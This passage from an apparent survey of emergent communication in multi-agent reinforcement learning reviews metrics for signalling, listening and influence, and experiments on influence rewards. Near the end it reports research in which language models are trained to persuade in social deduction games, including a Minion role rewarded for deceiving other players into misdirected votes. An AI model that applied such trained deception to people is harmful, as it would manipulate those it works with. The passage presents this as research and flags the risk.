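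In a game like Cleanup, where agents also walk, clean and harvest, one learning algorithm may earn more than another because its agents communicate better or just because they harvest better, as Lowe, Foerster and colleagues point out in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). Agents can also communicate without earning much more. Cao and colleagues' prosocial negotiators used their symbols but earned hardly more with them than without. And agents can sometimes coordinate just as well by convention, for instance by always passing each other on the right, and then a channel adds nothing to their reward even if they use it.

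So a higher reward with a channel suggests that the channel does something, but not what it does or how much.

### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues split communication into something the sender does and something the receiver does. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it has observed or on what it does. An agent shows positive listening if some message changes its behaviour:

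‖ π(o, m) − π(o, 0) ‖ > 0.

Here π(o, m) is the listener's policy when it observes o and receives message m, 0 is a blank message, and the bars denote the distance between the resulting courses of action.

Both definitions are deliberately loose, and nearly all trained agents with a communication channel meet them to some degree. Neither requires the messages to be useful. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) note in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that most ways of reacting to messages make an agent perform worse, especially before the speaker has a good code.

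Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to signal even when no other agent reacts to their messages, although they would seem to have no reason to do so. Their experiment is the main reason to be careful about the measures below.

### Measures of the sender

Speaker consistency, which Jaques and colleagues introduced, is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

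SC = Σ p(a, m) · log[ p(a, m) / (p(a)·p(m)) ],

with the probabilities estimated by counting how often each message and action occur together over many episodes. It is high when an agent announces what it is about to do. It is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing, whatever that agent talks about. A scout that reliably reports a dirty river and then goes on harvesting regardless therefore scores 0, although its reports could be very useful.

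Eccles and colleagues avoid this by replacing the action with x, everything the speaker has observed, done and heard so far:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x).

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and H(m | x) is the uncertainty about the message m that remains once x is known. The scout now scores well, but so does an agent that reports something irrelevant, such as its starting corner of the map.

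Context independence measures whether each symbol stands for one thing. For every concept c (say, "dirty river"), the researcher finds the message m_c that most strongly indicates it, and then averages over the concepts:

CI = average over c of p(m_c | c) · p(c | m_c).

Suppose the river is dirty half the time, and a sender uses two symbols interchangeably for "dirty" and one for "clean". Each symbol identifies the river's state perfectly, but context independence (CI) is only 0.75, the average of 0.5 × 1 for "dirty" and 1 × 1 for "clean". Speaker consistency would not penalise the synonyms. CI also requires a list of concepts, which is easy to write for coloured shapes and harder for a social dilemma.

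The entropy of the message distribution, H = −Σ π(m | o) · log π(m | o), is low when a sender nearly always responds to an observation o with the same message. An agent that sends the same symbol in every situation has the lowest possible entropy and conveys nothing, so entropy alone measures neither signalling nor listening, although researchers have often taken a low value as a sign of a stable code. *Emergent Language* describes two better scores, consistency = 1 − H(M | F)/H(M) and effectiveness = 1 − H(F | M)/H(F), where M is the message and F is the feature it describes. The sender with synonyms gets 0.67 for consistency and 1 for effectiveness, while the one that repeats a single symbol gets 0 for effectiveness.

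None of these numbers involves the listener at all.

### Measures of the listener

Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula as speaker consistency, but a is now the other agent's next action. In the river example, this measure came to 0.28 bits, but sender and listener might both have been reacting to the dirt. Lowe and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they class a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening.

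The measure can also fail in the other direction, because it pools all situations. Suppose two agents come to a fork, and one of them picks a side at random and announces it. Half the time, each path is blocked by a boulder that takes two agents to move, so the listener follows the speaker. The other half of the time, there is one apple on each side, so the listener takes the other path.

| Message | Boulders: listener goes left | Boulders: listener goes right | Apples: listener goes left | Apples: listener goes right | Pooled: left | Pooled: right |
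|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Right" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Within each situation, the mutual information between the message and the listener's action is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit, the maximum for two messages. Pooling the situations reduces it to 4 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0. Instantaneous coordination is therefore 0, even though the listener obeys or contradicts every message it hears.

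The causal influence of communication, which Lowe and colleagues and Jaques and colleagues developed independently, is meant to solve both problems. (Jaques and colleagues also used it as a training reward.) The researcher freezes a game at one moment, feeds the listener each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. With o₁ as the listener's observation and o₂ as the speaker's,

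p(a, m) = π₁(a | o₁, m) · π₂(m | o₂),

and the score is the mutual information computed from these probabilities for each game separately, then averaged over T test games:

CIC = (1/T) · Σ_games Σ_m Σ_a p(a, m) · log[ p(a, m) / (p(a)·p(m)) ].

The score at the fork is 1 bit. A dirty river cannot inflate it, because what the listener sees stays the same while the message changes.

However, the formula weights each message by how likely the speaker is to send it in that situation, so it can miss the influence of a perfectly reliable speaker. If the speaker is certain to say "left", then "left" has a weight of 1 and the score is log 1 = 0, even if the listener would have gone the other way on hearing "right". Weighting all messages equally solves this, but it tests the listener on messages that it might never hear in that situation. The score also covers only the next action, and a score for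 one speaker and one listener can miss information that several agents' messages supply only in combination (synergy).

### Agents that signalled to nobody

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on about the simplest game in which agents can both talk and act. Two agents play a matrix game like the Prisoner's Dilemma table, with 2, 4 or 8 actions each. One of them, chosen at random, sends a symbol from a vocabulary of 4, 6 or 10. The other sees it and sends one back. Then both act at the same time. Sending a message carries no penalty, and both agents see both payoff tables. Each agent has its own two-layer network and learns by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when they earn more reward than expected. Training lasted 250,000 episodes, with ten runs per condition.

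When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents never learned to signal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defected and earned 1.001 on average, and speaker consistency was 0. Since each agent could learn what the other always did, neither had any new information to send.

The researchers then drew every payoff at random in each round, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, to make the other agent's choice harder to guess. The agents now seemed to communicate. In the 2×2 games, speaker consistency was 0.187, against 0.001 for random messages. Context independence was 0.408, against 0.137, and message entropy fell from 1.386 to 1.116. A plot of one pair's policies showed an agent clearly signalling its next action.

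As a control, Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages they scrambled. Each agent chose a message as before, but both agents received a random symbol instead, so no message could have any effect on anyone. They also tried leaving the message output untrained, and giving each agent completely separate networks for acting and for speaking. Speaker consistency came out as follows:

| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
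|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for acting and speaking | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The scrambled agents signalled as much as the normal ones and earned about as much, 1.42 per round against 1.43 in the 2×2 games. In this case, the finer measures would have given the wrong answer, while comparing rewards would have given the right one.

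Causal influence also gave the right answer, but the published scores evidently include a constant. By the formula above, a listener that ignores messages should get the minimum score of 0, but the published minimums were 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for the 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 games. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages. The average score in the 2×2 games was 1.408, only 0.022 above the minimum, while a listener with two actions could score at most 0.69 above it. Scores were within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of the 2×2 games, 97.9% of the 4×4 games and 99.9% of the 8×8 games. So messages had a little influence in the smallest games and practically none in the largest.

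### Where the signals came from

The effect arose because each agent's action and message came from two outputs attached to the same final layer. To choose between two actions, the network has to represent the situations that call for each one differently in that layer. The message output uses the same layer, so it will tend to send different symbols for the two groups of situations, even if its own weights are random and untrained. That explains why untrained message outputs scored 0.171 and why separate networks nearly removed the effect. This explanation fits the 4×4 games less well, because agents with separate networks still reached 0.124 there, about a quarter of the normal value.

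The listeners could have used these accidental signals, since it normally helps to know what the other agent is about to do, but they didn't. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to predict an agent's action with and without its message. Including the message barely changed their accuracy. Both agents could already see both payoff tables, so the message repeated what the listener could work out.

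The main limit on the result is also that the game gave listeners almost nothing to learn from messages, whereas agents in Cleanup see different parts of the map. The games were tiny, each message was a single symbol, and the influence score covered only the next action. A variant with another algorithm and a memory of five rounds gave the same pattern in the 2×2 games (0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks), so the result doesn't depend on REINFORCE. Lowe and colleagues suspect that this failure can occur wherever agents share layers between acting and speaking, as many do, though they do not argue that this exact failure is common. That possibility is reason enough to run the scrambled control before trusting any measure of signalling.

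### Why switching the channel off misleads

To test whether agents listen to messages, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents from scratch with a channel and another without it. Setting all messages to 0 in trained agents and checking whether they do worse is less reliable, because neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they saw in training. An agent that has never received a row of zeros may do worse for that reason alone, even if the messages contained no information.

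They also looked at the weights that connect the message input to the rest of the listener's network. If these are all 0, the agent cannot be listening. But large weights don't prove that it is. In the matrix games, the message weights were about as large as the payoff weights, although the agents mostly ignored the messages.

Another remedy is to replace each message with a realistic one from somewhere else. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, did this with language models that work on a problem in sequence and pass on their internal activations instead of text. They compared the final model's accuracy with no message, with the real message, and with a message that the sender had produced for a different problem of about the same length. The total effect of the channel then splits exactly into two parts: what the model gains or loses from receiving a message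 about the wrong problem, and what it gains or loses when the message is about the right one. The effects, in percentage points of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, were:

| Model and test | Total effect of the channel | Effect of a message about the wrong problem | Added effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K (school problems) | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
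| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 (competition problems) | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the model used the messages' content, and the benefit almost made up for the harm from receiving a message at all. Comparing accuracy with and without the channel would therefore have suggested that the channel did nothing. In the MATH-500 rows, messages about the wrong problem were enough to produce more than half of the gain. So a higher score with a channel doesn't show that the listener used the messages' content, which is a stronger caveat than the one Lowe and colleagues gave.

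The samples were small, between 40 and 100 problems, and the right content could well have had no effect on the 8B model. On GSM8K, the 4B model did about as well without the second model, using a message it had generated itself with the same amount of computation.

These models share a goal, so the percentages are not evidence about social dilemmas, but the method is easy to apply there. A researcher can give a listener in Cleanup a message that the same speaker sent in another episode, which keeps the input realistic but removes its connection to the current state of the river.

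### Effects over many steps

Messages often matter later than the next action. "Treasure on the right" may change a whole walk without changing the first step. Eccles and colleagues extended causal influence to cover everything the listener has heard so far:

CIC(x) = Σ_a π(a | x) · log[ π(a | x) / π̄(a | x′) ].

Here x is the listener's full history, x′ is the same history without the messages, and π̄ is a prediction of the listener's average behaviour made without knowing the messages. π̄ comes from running the listener's own network with zeros in place of the messages and training the output to match the listener's real behaviour. This training teaches the network to treat the zeros as "message unknown" rather than as an unfamiliar input. Unlike the one-step formula, the score is also high when a reliable speaker reports something the listener cannot see, because the listener's actions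 are then hard to predict without the messages and easy to predict with them.

Eccles and colleagues used this quantity mainly as a training aid, but they also tested listening directly. In their game Treasure Hunt, one agent can see which of four tunnels holds a treasure but cannot reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search. They communicate with five symbols, and both earn 1 for each treasure found. In a typical successful pair, one symbol indicated the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. After 100 steps, the researchers replaced all messages with that symbol. The collector then reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average, against 101 with the real messages. In the best pair, the time fell from 85 steps to 41. Unlike any single influence score, the test shows both that the messages steered the collector and what the symbol meant to it. However, these agents shared a reward,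 and the paper leaves open how such agents would fare with conflicting interests, where reacting to messages makes an agent easier to exploit.

The influence of messages also changes during learning. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) reports the one-step score frame by frame for a new learner that receives directions from a trained guide in a navigation task. The score tended to fall during training, probably because the learner came to know the way. Someone who measured it only at the end might have concluded that the guide's messages hardly mattered.

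Averages over an episode can mislead in a similar way, because if a few messages decide the outcome, averaging over every step dilutes their influence. In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (2024), agents came to use the channel only sparsely, so the study examined them with interpretability tools. Saliency maps show which inputs most affect a network's output, perturbations change an input to see the effect, and diagnostic classifiers, like linear probes, show what information the network holds.

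### Longer messages and real dialogue

A message of several symbols can have structure, with one symbol giving the colour and another the shape. Context independence suits such messages because it can be computed symbol by symbol, while the entropy scores treat each whole message as one unit. Researchers also test agents on combinations not seen in training, such as a red cube after training on red spheres and blue cubes. If the listener still picks the right object, the agents must be reusing parts of messages. *Emergent Language* found that such tests of meaning are widely used, and that the measures of signalling and listening are established but less common. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), another survey, concludes that no single metric is best.

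*Emergent Language* describes the message effect, a measure for agents that talk back and forth. It compares how an agent responds to a message with how it would respond on average to other messages, counting both its reply and its action. It can therefore detect the effect of a question that changes only the reply.

More recent work on dialogue also looks at what the listener already knows. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) divides the number of things that two exploring agents have both seen by the number that at least one has seen. It then repeats the calculation, counting things that each agent has either seen or heard about. If one agent has seen the river and the apples, and the other the apples and a wall, the first ratio is 1/3. Once the first agent mentions the river, the second ratio is 2/3. Another score is positive if a speaker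 prefers to mention things that are new to its listener. A measure of this kind would have revealed the problem in the matrix games, because the messages there contained nothing new to the listener. It still doesn't show whether the listener acted on what it heard.

### When language models send each other numbers

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) brought these questions back to social dilemmas. Pairs of language models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. In some conditions, each agent could send only ten numbers, with no agreed meaning. The prompt also gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, none of which is a current flagship.

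The messages had a lot of structure. When the models were told to write in decimal numbers, the five most frequent numbers made up between 65% and 100% of the numbers they sent in one-shot games, and these were mostly payoffs from the game. In Snowdrift, where each player would rather leave the other to clear a blocked road, the payoff is 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for exploiting a cooperator. The most common exchange was ten 3s from the cooperative agent, which then cooperated, and ten 5s from the selfish one, which then defected. This gives high speaker consistency, but the personality in the prompt could have produced both the numbers and the action. The personality's role is much like that of the shared layer in the networks of Lowe and colleagues.

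Buscemi and colleagues computed the mutual information between an agent's action and the most frequent number in the message it received, separately for each model, game and pair of personalities. They shuffled the messages across runs to see how large this value gets by chance, and counted how many combinations were significant at the 5% level in one-shot games. As a control, they replaced the agents' messages with random numbers from a program.

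| Source of the numbers | Combinations with a significant link to the receiver's action |
|---|---|
| Agents told to send a message | 21 of 60 |
| Agents told to write random numbers | 23 of 57 |
| Random numbers from a program | 0 of 53 |

About three in 57 would pass by chance, so the first two rows are far above chance and the control is not, which shows that the test does not produce spurious links. If the numbers work as a code, the middle row is odd, because agents with no instruction to communicate produced just as many links. One possible explanation is that the second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's. If the second agent's numbers were a response to the first agent's, and the first agent's later action was in keeping with its own numbers, that action would be linked to the second agent's numbers even if the first agent ignored them. Giving receivers messages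 from other runs, as Zhang and Emu did, would settle this.

Receiving random numbers also reduced cooperation. Two cooperative copies of Mistral Large that received them cooperated 59% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 95% in the other conditions. A test that only compared play with and without messages would have found a large effect of "communication", even though which numbers the models received made no detectable difference.

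### Which measures to report together

Each measure fails in a known way, so researchers should choose a set whose failures do not overlap:

| What it establishes | Measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The channel affects outcomes | Each agent's reward | Agents trained from scratch without a channel |
| Messages carry information | Mutual information between messages and the speaker's history | Agents trained with scrambled messages |
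| Messages change what the listener does | Causal influence within each situation, over several steps | The score of a listener that ignores messages |
| The content matters | Reward and behaviour with the real messages | The same listener with messages from other episodes |

In a mixed-motive game, the rewards in the first row should be separate for speaker and listener, because a group average would hide manipulation.

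Metric names need to be accompanied by their formulas, because researchers use the same names for different measures. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening as the gain in reward from switching communication on. It uses "speaker consistency" for the similarity between messages that agents send about the same type of event, so an agent that always sends the same message would get a perfect score. Its best evidence of listening is a single episode in which one agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and at the next step a teammate that is blind by design turns round and heads towards it.

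## Rewarding agents for influencing one another

Causal influence can serve as a reward as well as a measure. An agent rewarded for changing what another agent does has a reason to send messages that others react to, even before those reactions bring it any reward from the environment. Jaques and colleagues built such a reward because self-interested agents had mostly failed to learn either cheap talk or cooperation without one.

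### Calculating the reward

In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent normally learns only from e, the game's reward from apples and fines. Jaques and colleagues changed this reward to r = α·e + β·c, where c is the influence reward and α and β are weights they choose.

To calculate c at one step, the training program takes the action aₖ that agent k actually chose and looks up how likely agent j is to respond with each of its own actions. It then replaces aₖ with other actions that k could have chosen and looks up j's response to each of them. The average of these responses, weighted by how likely k was to choose each action, shows how j would act without knowing what k did. The reward is the distance between j's response to the real action and this average, added up over the other agents:

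cₖ = Σ_j KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) ‖ p(aⱼ | z) ], where p(aⱼ | z) = Σ_ã p(aⱼ | ã, z) · p(ã | z).

Here z is everything that j sees and remembers, and ã ranges over the actions available to k. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q. It equals Σ p · log(p/q), which is 0 when p and q are the same.

Suppose agent k can see the apple field and agent j cannot. At some time step, k walks towards the field with probability 0.2 and stands still with probability 0.8. If k walks, j heads for the field with probability 0.9, and if k stands still, with probability 0.15. Averaged over k's two actions, j heads for the field with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30.

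| What k does | Probability | Chance that j heads for the field | Influence reward for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks towards the field | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.7) = 1.15 bits |
| Stands still | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.15·log₂(0.15/0.3) + 0.85·log₂(0.85/0.7) = 0.09 bits |

On average k earns 0.2 × 1.15 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.30 bits, which is exactly the mutual information between the two agents' actions in this situation. That holds in general, because mutual information can be rewritten as an average of KL divergences:

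I(Aⱼ; Aₖ | z) = Σ p(aₖ | z) · KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) ‖ p(aⱼ | z) ].

An agent that maximises its influence reward therefore maximises this mutual information in expectation. Jaques and colleagues still reward each action separately, so that k can more easily learn which of its actions had the effect. In the example, the rare action earns about 13 times as much reward as the common one. As with the causal influence score, an agent that always did the same thing would get no reward. The reward therefore favours agents whose behaviour varies in a way that others respond to, which is already quite close to signalling.

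As a first check, the researchers shut one agent in a box. Another agent could open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. When rewarded only for apples, this second agent never opened the box. With the influence reward, it opened the box in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps.

### Three experiments

The main experiments used groups of five agents with separate networks, trained with A3C, a standard algorithm in which many copies of an agent gather experience in parallel. Each experiment compared agents that received the influence reward with plain A3C agents and with a version that had the same extra inputs or components but no influence reward. For each condition, Jaques and colleagues searched over learning rates and other settings and reported results for the best combination, using five random seeds.

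In the first experiment, some agents were influencers. They moved first, and the other agents could see their actions even when the influencers were out of view. The program read the other agents' responses directly from their networks, so training was centralised. Seeing the actions helped a little by itself, but the influence reward eventually led the group to collect significantly more apples in both games.

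In one run of Cleanup with a single influencer, the reward led the influencer to move only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stand still, while the other agents wandered about waiting for apples to grow. When it set off towards an apple that a second agent couldn't see, the second agent changed its plans, because the movement meant that there was an apple in that direction. When it stood still, an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this code of two signals to the waggle dance bees use to tell each other where food is.

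The second experiment added the cheap-talk channel. The influence reward measured how much an agent's symbol changed the other agents' actions at the next step. The network output that picked the symbols received this reward, while the part that chose actions learned only from the game's reward. In Cleanup, the best setting for the message output was α = 0, so it learned entirely from influence. These agents learned faster than agents whose messages were trained on the game's reward, and they collected significantly more reward for most of training.

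Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. In those moments, instantaneous coordination between speakers' symbols and listeners' actions was high, while agents without the influence reward showed almost none. The researchers interpret this to mean that listeners ignore a speaker most of the time and react when its message is useful.

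The third experiment removed the need to look inside other agents' networks. Each agent trained a model of other agents to predict everyone's next action from their previous actions and its own view of the map. The agent could then work out its influence by putting alternative actions of its own into the model. It earned the influence reward only for agents it could see, because the model predicted their actions better. This restriction may also have encouraged agents to stay close together. Training the model without using it for a reward already gave better results than plain A3C, and adding the influence reward improved them further.

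The final collective rewards were as follows. The second row is the earlier best result, from the agents of Hughes and colleagues that disliked inequality:

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through a channel | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

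Jaques and colleagues point out that influence agents beat the earlier best scores without seeing each other's rewards, whereas inequity-averse agents need to see them. But no version beat those scores in both games. The version with a learned model did so only in Cleanup, and the other two did so only in Harvest. The version with a channel also scored below the version without one in both games. This comparison was not controlled, but it gives no reason to think that the channel made these groups successful.

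### From influence to cooperation

Agents with the same components but no influence reward earned less as a group, which is good evidence that the reward raised income. The size of the gain is less certain. Picking the best of many noisy results overstates how well a method would do in a fresh run, and the influence agents had more settings to tune, such as the reward's weight, how gradually it was introduced and the number of influencers. Jaques and colleagues partly address this by showing that the advantage remains across the five best settings.

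Like Hughes and colleagues, they also left out runs of Harvest in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such runs score very well because four agents deplete the apples more slowly than five. As a further check, they multiplied the collective reward by a measure of equality between agents, and the influence agents still scored higher.

It is harder to show that communication caused the cooperation. Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 training conditions, with different settings and seeds, and found that agents that were influenced more by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They take this as evidence that the messages contained information useful to the listener.

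But the conditions differed in much more than influence. With a good learning rate, an agent may learn both to respond to messages and to pick apples efficiently, so the two would be correlated even if the messages were worthless. To rule this out, a researcher would need to keep the training condition fixed and change only the messages, for instance by giving trained listeners messages from other episodes.

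Influence can also be harmful, and the formula doesn't take into account whether j, or even k, is better off. An agent could gain influence by using its beam to chase others away from the apples. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the same point about the reward and proposes a different objective, in which each agent tries to keep control over its own future, or over others' futures if it is altruistic.

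Jaques and colleagues accept that influence through actions can be uncooperative but argue that influence through messages avoids the problem. A listener can ignore messages, and because its actions are trained only on the game's reward, it should respond to a message only when doing so helps it. They add that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, so that listeners can learn to ignore a liar.

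I find this argument incomplete for two reasons, both of which matter in a social dilemma.

A listener that is still learning can react to messages that lower its reward, as the manipulated receivers did in Noukhovitch and colleagues' work. A message can also help its listener but hurt the group. In Harvest, for example, telling an agent where the apples are helps that agent, but it also helps strip the field faster.

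### Later tests of the influence reward

Later tests have been less favourable, though none of them repeats the original experiment. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) combined influence with curiosity in the same two games and found no conclusive evidence that either extra reward changed the results. Its agents learned by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a more recent algorithm than A3C, with untuned settings. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (timf34), a copy of the public code that Jaques helped to write, also gives results only for untuned PPO and lists A3C as untested.

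In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) tuned each method. They trained groups of five agents with PPO and rewarded every agent for influencing the agents it could see. In Cleanup, these agents did only slightly better than agents trained with PPO without the extra reward. They did about as well as agents given a curiosity reward, which an agent gets for reaching situations it predicted badly and which has nothing to do with other agents. Agents whose reward depended directly on the others' rewards did clearly better than those given influence or curiosity rewards. In Harvest, most of the methods did about equally well.

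However, Xiang and colleagues trained for at most one million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues, in their first experiment, gradually increased the weight of the influence reward over 20 to 350 million steps. Xiang and colleagues therefore found that the reward doesn't help quickly, but they didn't test whether it helps after long training.

More recent work has not settled the question. Guo and colleagues did not include the influence reward among their baselines in SocialJax. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) again combine influence with curiosity in *PIMAEX*, but they do so to help groups of agents explore.

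### Training the listener too

The influence reward goes to the speaker, which receives nothing until a listener reacts. Eccles and colleagues instead gave both the speaker and the listener a training incentive, so that one can start using the channel before the other does.

Babbling is hard to escape because a slightly informative message may not change the listener's best guess. Suppose that guess is right 60% of the time without messages, and a nearly random message lowers this to 58%. It is still the best guess, so the listener should ignore the message, and the speaker learns nothing from the listener's behaviour.

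The speaker's incentive is a term that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = −λ·H(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)².

The first part pushes the speaker to use all its symbols about equally often overall. The second pushes its uncertainty about which symbol to send in a particular situation towards a target, usually half the maximum. With four symbols, the maximum is 2 bits and the target is 1 bit, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely symbols. Maximising the mutual information between messages and situations alone led to poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues suspect the reason is that the best policies for that goal are fully deterministic, and the learning signal becomes infinite for such policies.

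The listener's incentive is the total difference between its action probabilities with the messages and its estimated probabilities without them:

L = −Σ_a | π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′) |.

Eccles and colleagues tested both incentives in a task where the speaker sees one handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener sees another digit and has to name the sum of the two. The incentives made the code easier to learn and improved performance in Treasure Hunt. They are meant to get agents using the channel, after which the shared reward can favour the useful codes. Eccles and colleagues don't expect them to produce good communication directly. Agents with conflicting interests have no shared reward to favour useful codes.

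### Whether rewarded communication is emergent

If emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody directly rewarded, the influence in these experiments was not emergent. In the Cleanup channel experiment, the message output was trained only on the influence reward. The model of other agents in the third experiment wasn't emergent either, because the researchers added it and trained it to predict their behaviour. Mon-Williams and colleagues, by contrast, found partner models in agents with only a task reward.

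The code itself is more plausibly emergent. The researchers rewarded the use of signals but did not choose what each signal would mean. Nobody rewarded the influencer in Cleanup for using its movements to show where the apples were, or chose the symbol that stood for the rightmost tunnel in Treasure Hunt.

In the first experiment, Jaques and colleagues also tried giving the influence reward to the agent that was influenced, and the best setting for Cleanup included this reward. That setting had one influencer, as did the run with the apple signals. If the run used that setting, the second agent was rewarded for following the signals as well as for collecting apples, so its attention to the signals is weaker evidence that they were useful.

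### Language models that read and persuade

Language models already share a language, so an influence reward can shape what they say rather than whether they use a communication channel at all. Researchers have tried this in social deduction games, where some players have hidden roles that the others try to identify through discussion.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) uses a game based on Among Us. One player is an imposter who kills the other players, called crewmates. When a crewmate finds a body, each player speaks twice, and then everyone votes on whom to eject. After each message, the program queries every crewmate for its current vote. A crewmate's message earns a reward if it moves the others' answers towards the real imposter, and the listeners train to name the imposter correctly.

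Unlike the reward of Jaques and colleagues, this one depends on whether a message moves the other players towards the truth. A message that makes them suspect an innocent player lowers the reward, however large its effect. Crewmates trained this way won twice as often as crewmates trained with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models over four times their size. They accused suspects directly and gave evidence. However, the method was tested on influence within a team that shares a goal, and computing the reward requires knowing who the imposter is.

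Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, separated the two skills. They first rewarded models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters only for winning, in six different games, which was unreliable. In Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out hidden wolves, the average reward reached 0.88 at one point but ended at about 0.38. The clearest exception was in Avalon, a game of hidden good and evil teams, when the model always played the Assassin, who can win at the end by identifying one particular opponent. Rewarding only wins was enough to teach the model this role, probably because winning depended so heavily on a single guess.

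Zhang and colleagues then defined a reward for reading others and a reward for influencing them:

R_read = average over decisions of score(stated belief, true hidden roles)

R_inf = average over messages of score(intended effect, other players' later actions, true roles)

For a set of suspected wolves, the reading score is F1, which combines the share of suspects who are wolves with the share of all wolves who were suspected. With the reading reward, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from about 0.55 to 0.78 at telling the teams apart in Avalon, and from 0.46 to 0.65 at finding the wolves in Werewolf.

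Influence was harder to teach. In one test in Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team, then read a message from the trained model and voted again. This is close to the counterfactual in Jaques and colleagues' reward, since the same players respond to the same situation with and without the message. After training, the final vote went the intended way more often for all five models, by 10.6% to 21.3%. In another test, the model played a Minion, who tries to turn the vote away from a hidden wolf and onto a player it chooses. Votes for that player rose by 2.1% to 28.7%, depending on the model.

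An agent that influences others can hurt its own side if it misjudges them. In Werewolf, a villager that persuades well but suspects the wrong player can lead the village to vote out another villager. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues tried prompts that told villagers to track their beliefs, to plan their influence, or to do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games with neither instruction, 12% when told only to plan its influence, and 34% when told to do both.

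For the full games, they combined the two rewards with smaller ones for events such as voting out a wolf, and with penalties for badly formatted answers and for revealing secret information. One model played every role on the trained side. Its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player game. The nine-player version also won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine other opponent models. In a blind comparison, raters gave its games an overall score of 2.52 out of 5, compared with 1.43 for the untrained model's, but they didn't find its play significantly more human-like.

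Zhang and colleagues did not reward winning directly in these runs, and they treat the win rate as a separate test. But the training rewarded villagers for voting out wolves, which is how villagers win, so the test is not fully separate. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from persuasion. The players who followed the trained model's suggestions were mostly copies of it, and they could have learned a convention such as voting for whomever the first speaker accuses. The Avalon and Minion tests avoid this problem because the other players were fixed models. Even then, Zhang and colleagues note, a message might have worked through evidence, confidence, repetition or a quirk of the listening model.

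The Minion test also shows that a reward for influence can train deception, because the Minion succeeds when the other players vote against their own interests. Zhang and colleagues describe the skill as dual-use and suggest that influence rewards in deployed systems may need limits based on truthfulness, consent and the user's autonomy.

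## Models of a partner inside the agent

An agent that can tell what its partner is good at or about to do can adjust its own behaviour. Papers often report that trained agents "model" their partners, which can mean three different things. Suppose an agent shares a kitchen with a partner who is quick at filling pots and slow at serving. One claim is that a network can predict the partner's actions, such as fetching an onion next. Another is that a researcher can decode the partner's speed from the agent's activations, usually with a linear probe. The strongest claim is that the agent uses this information, so that changing it inside the agent would change the agent's behaviour.

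An agent may predict its partner accurately, or carry decodable information about it, without using that information to choose its actions. The LLAMA-2 model that Riemer and colleagues tested predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played about as badly as chance. Information can also be decodable by accident, as it was from the signals in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games.

### An observer that learns to predict

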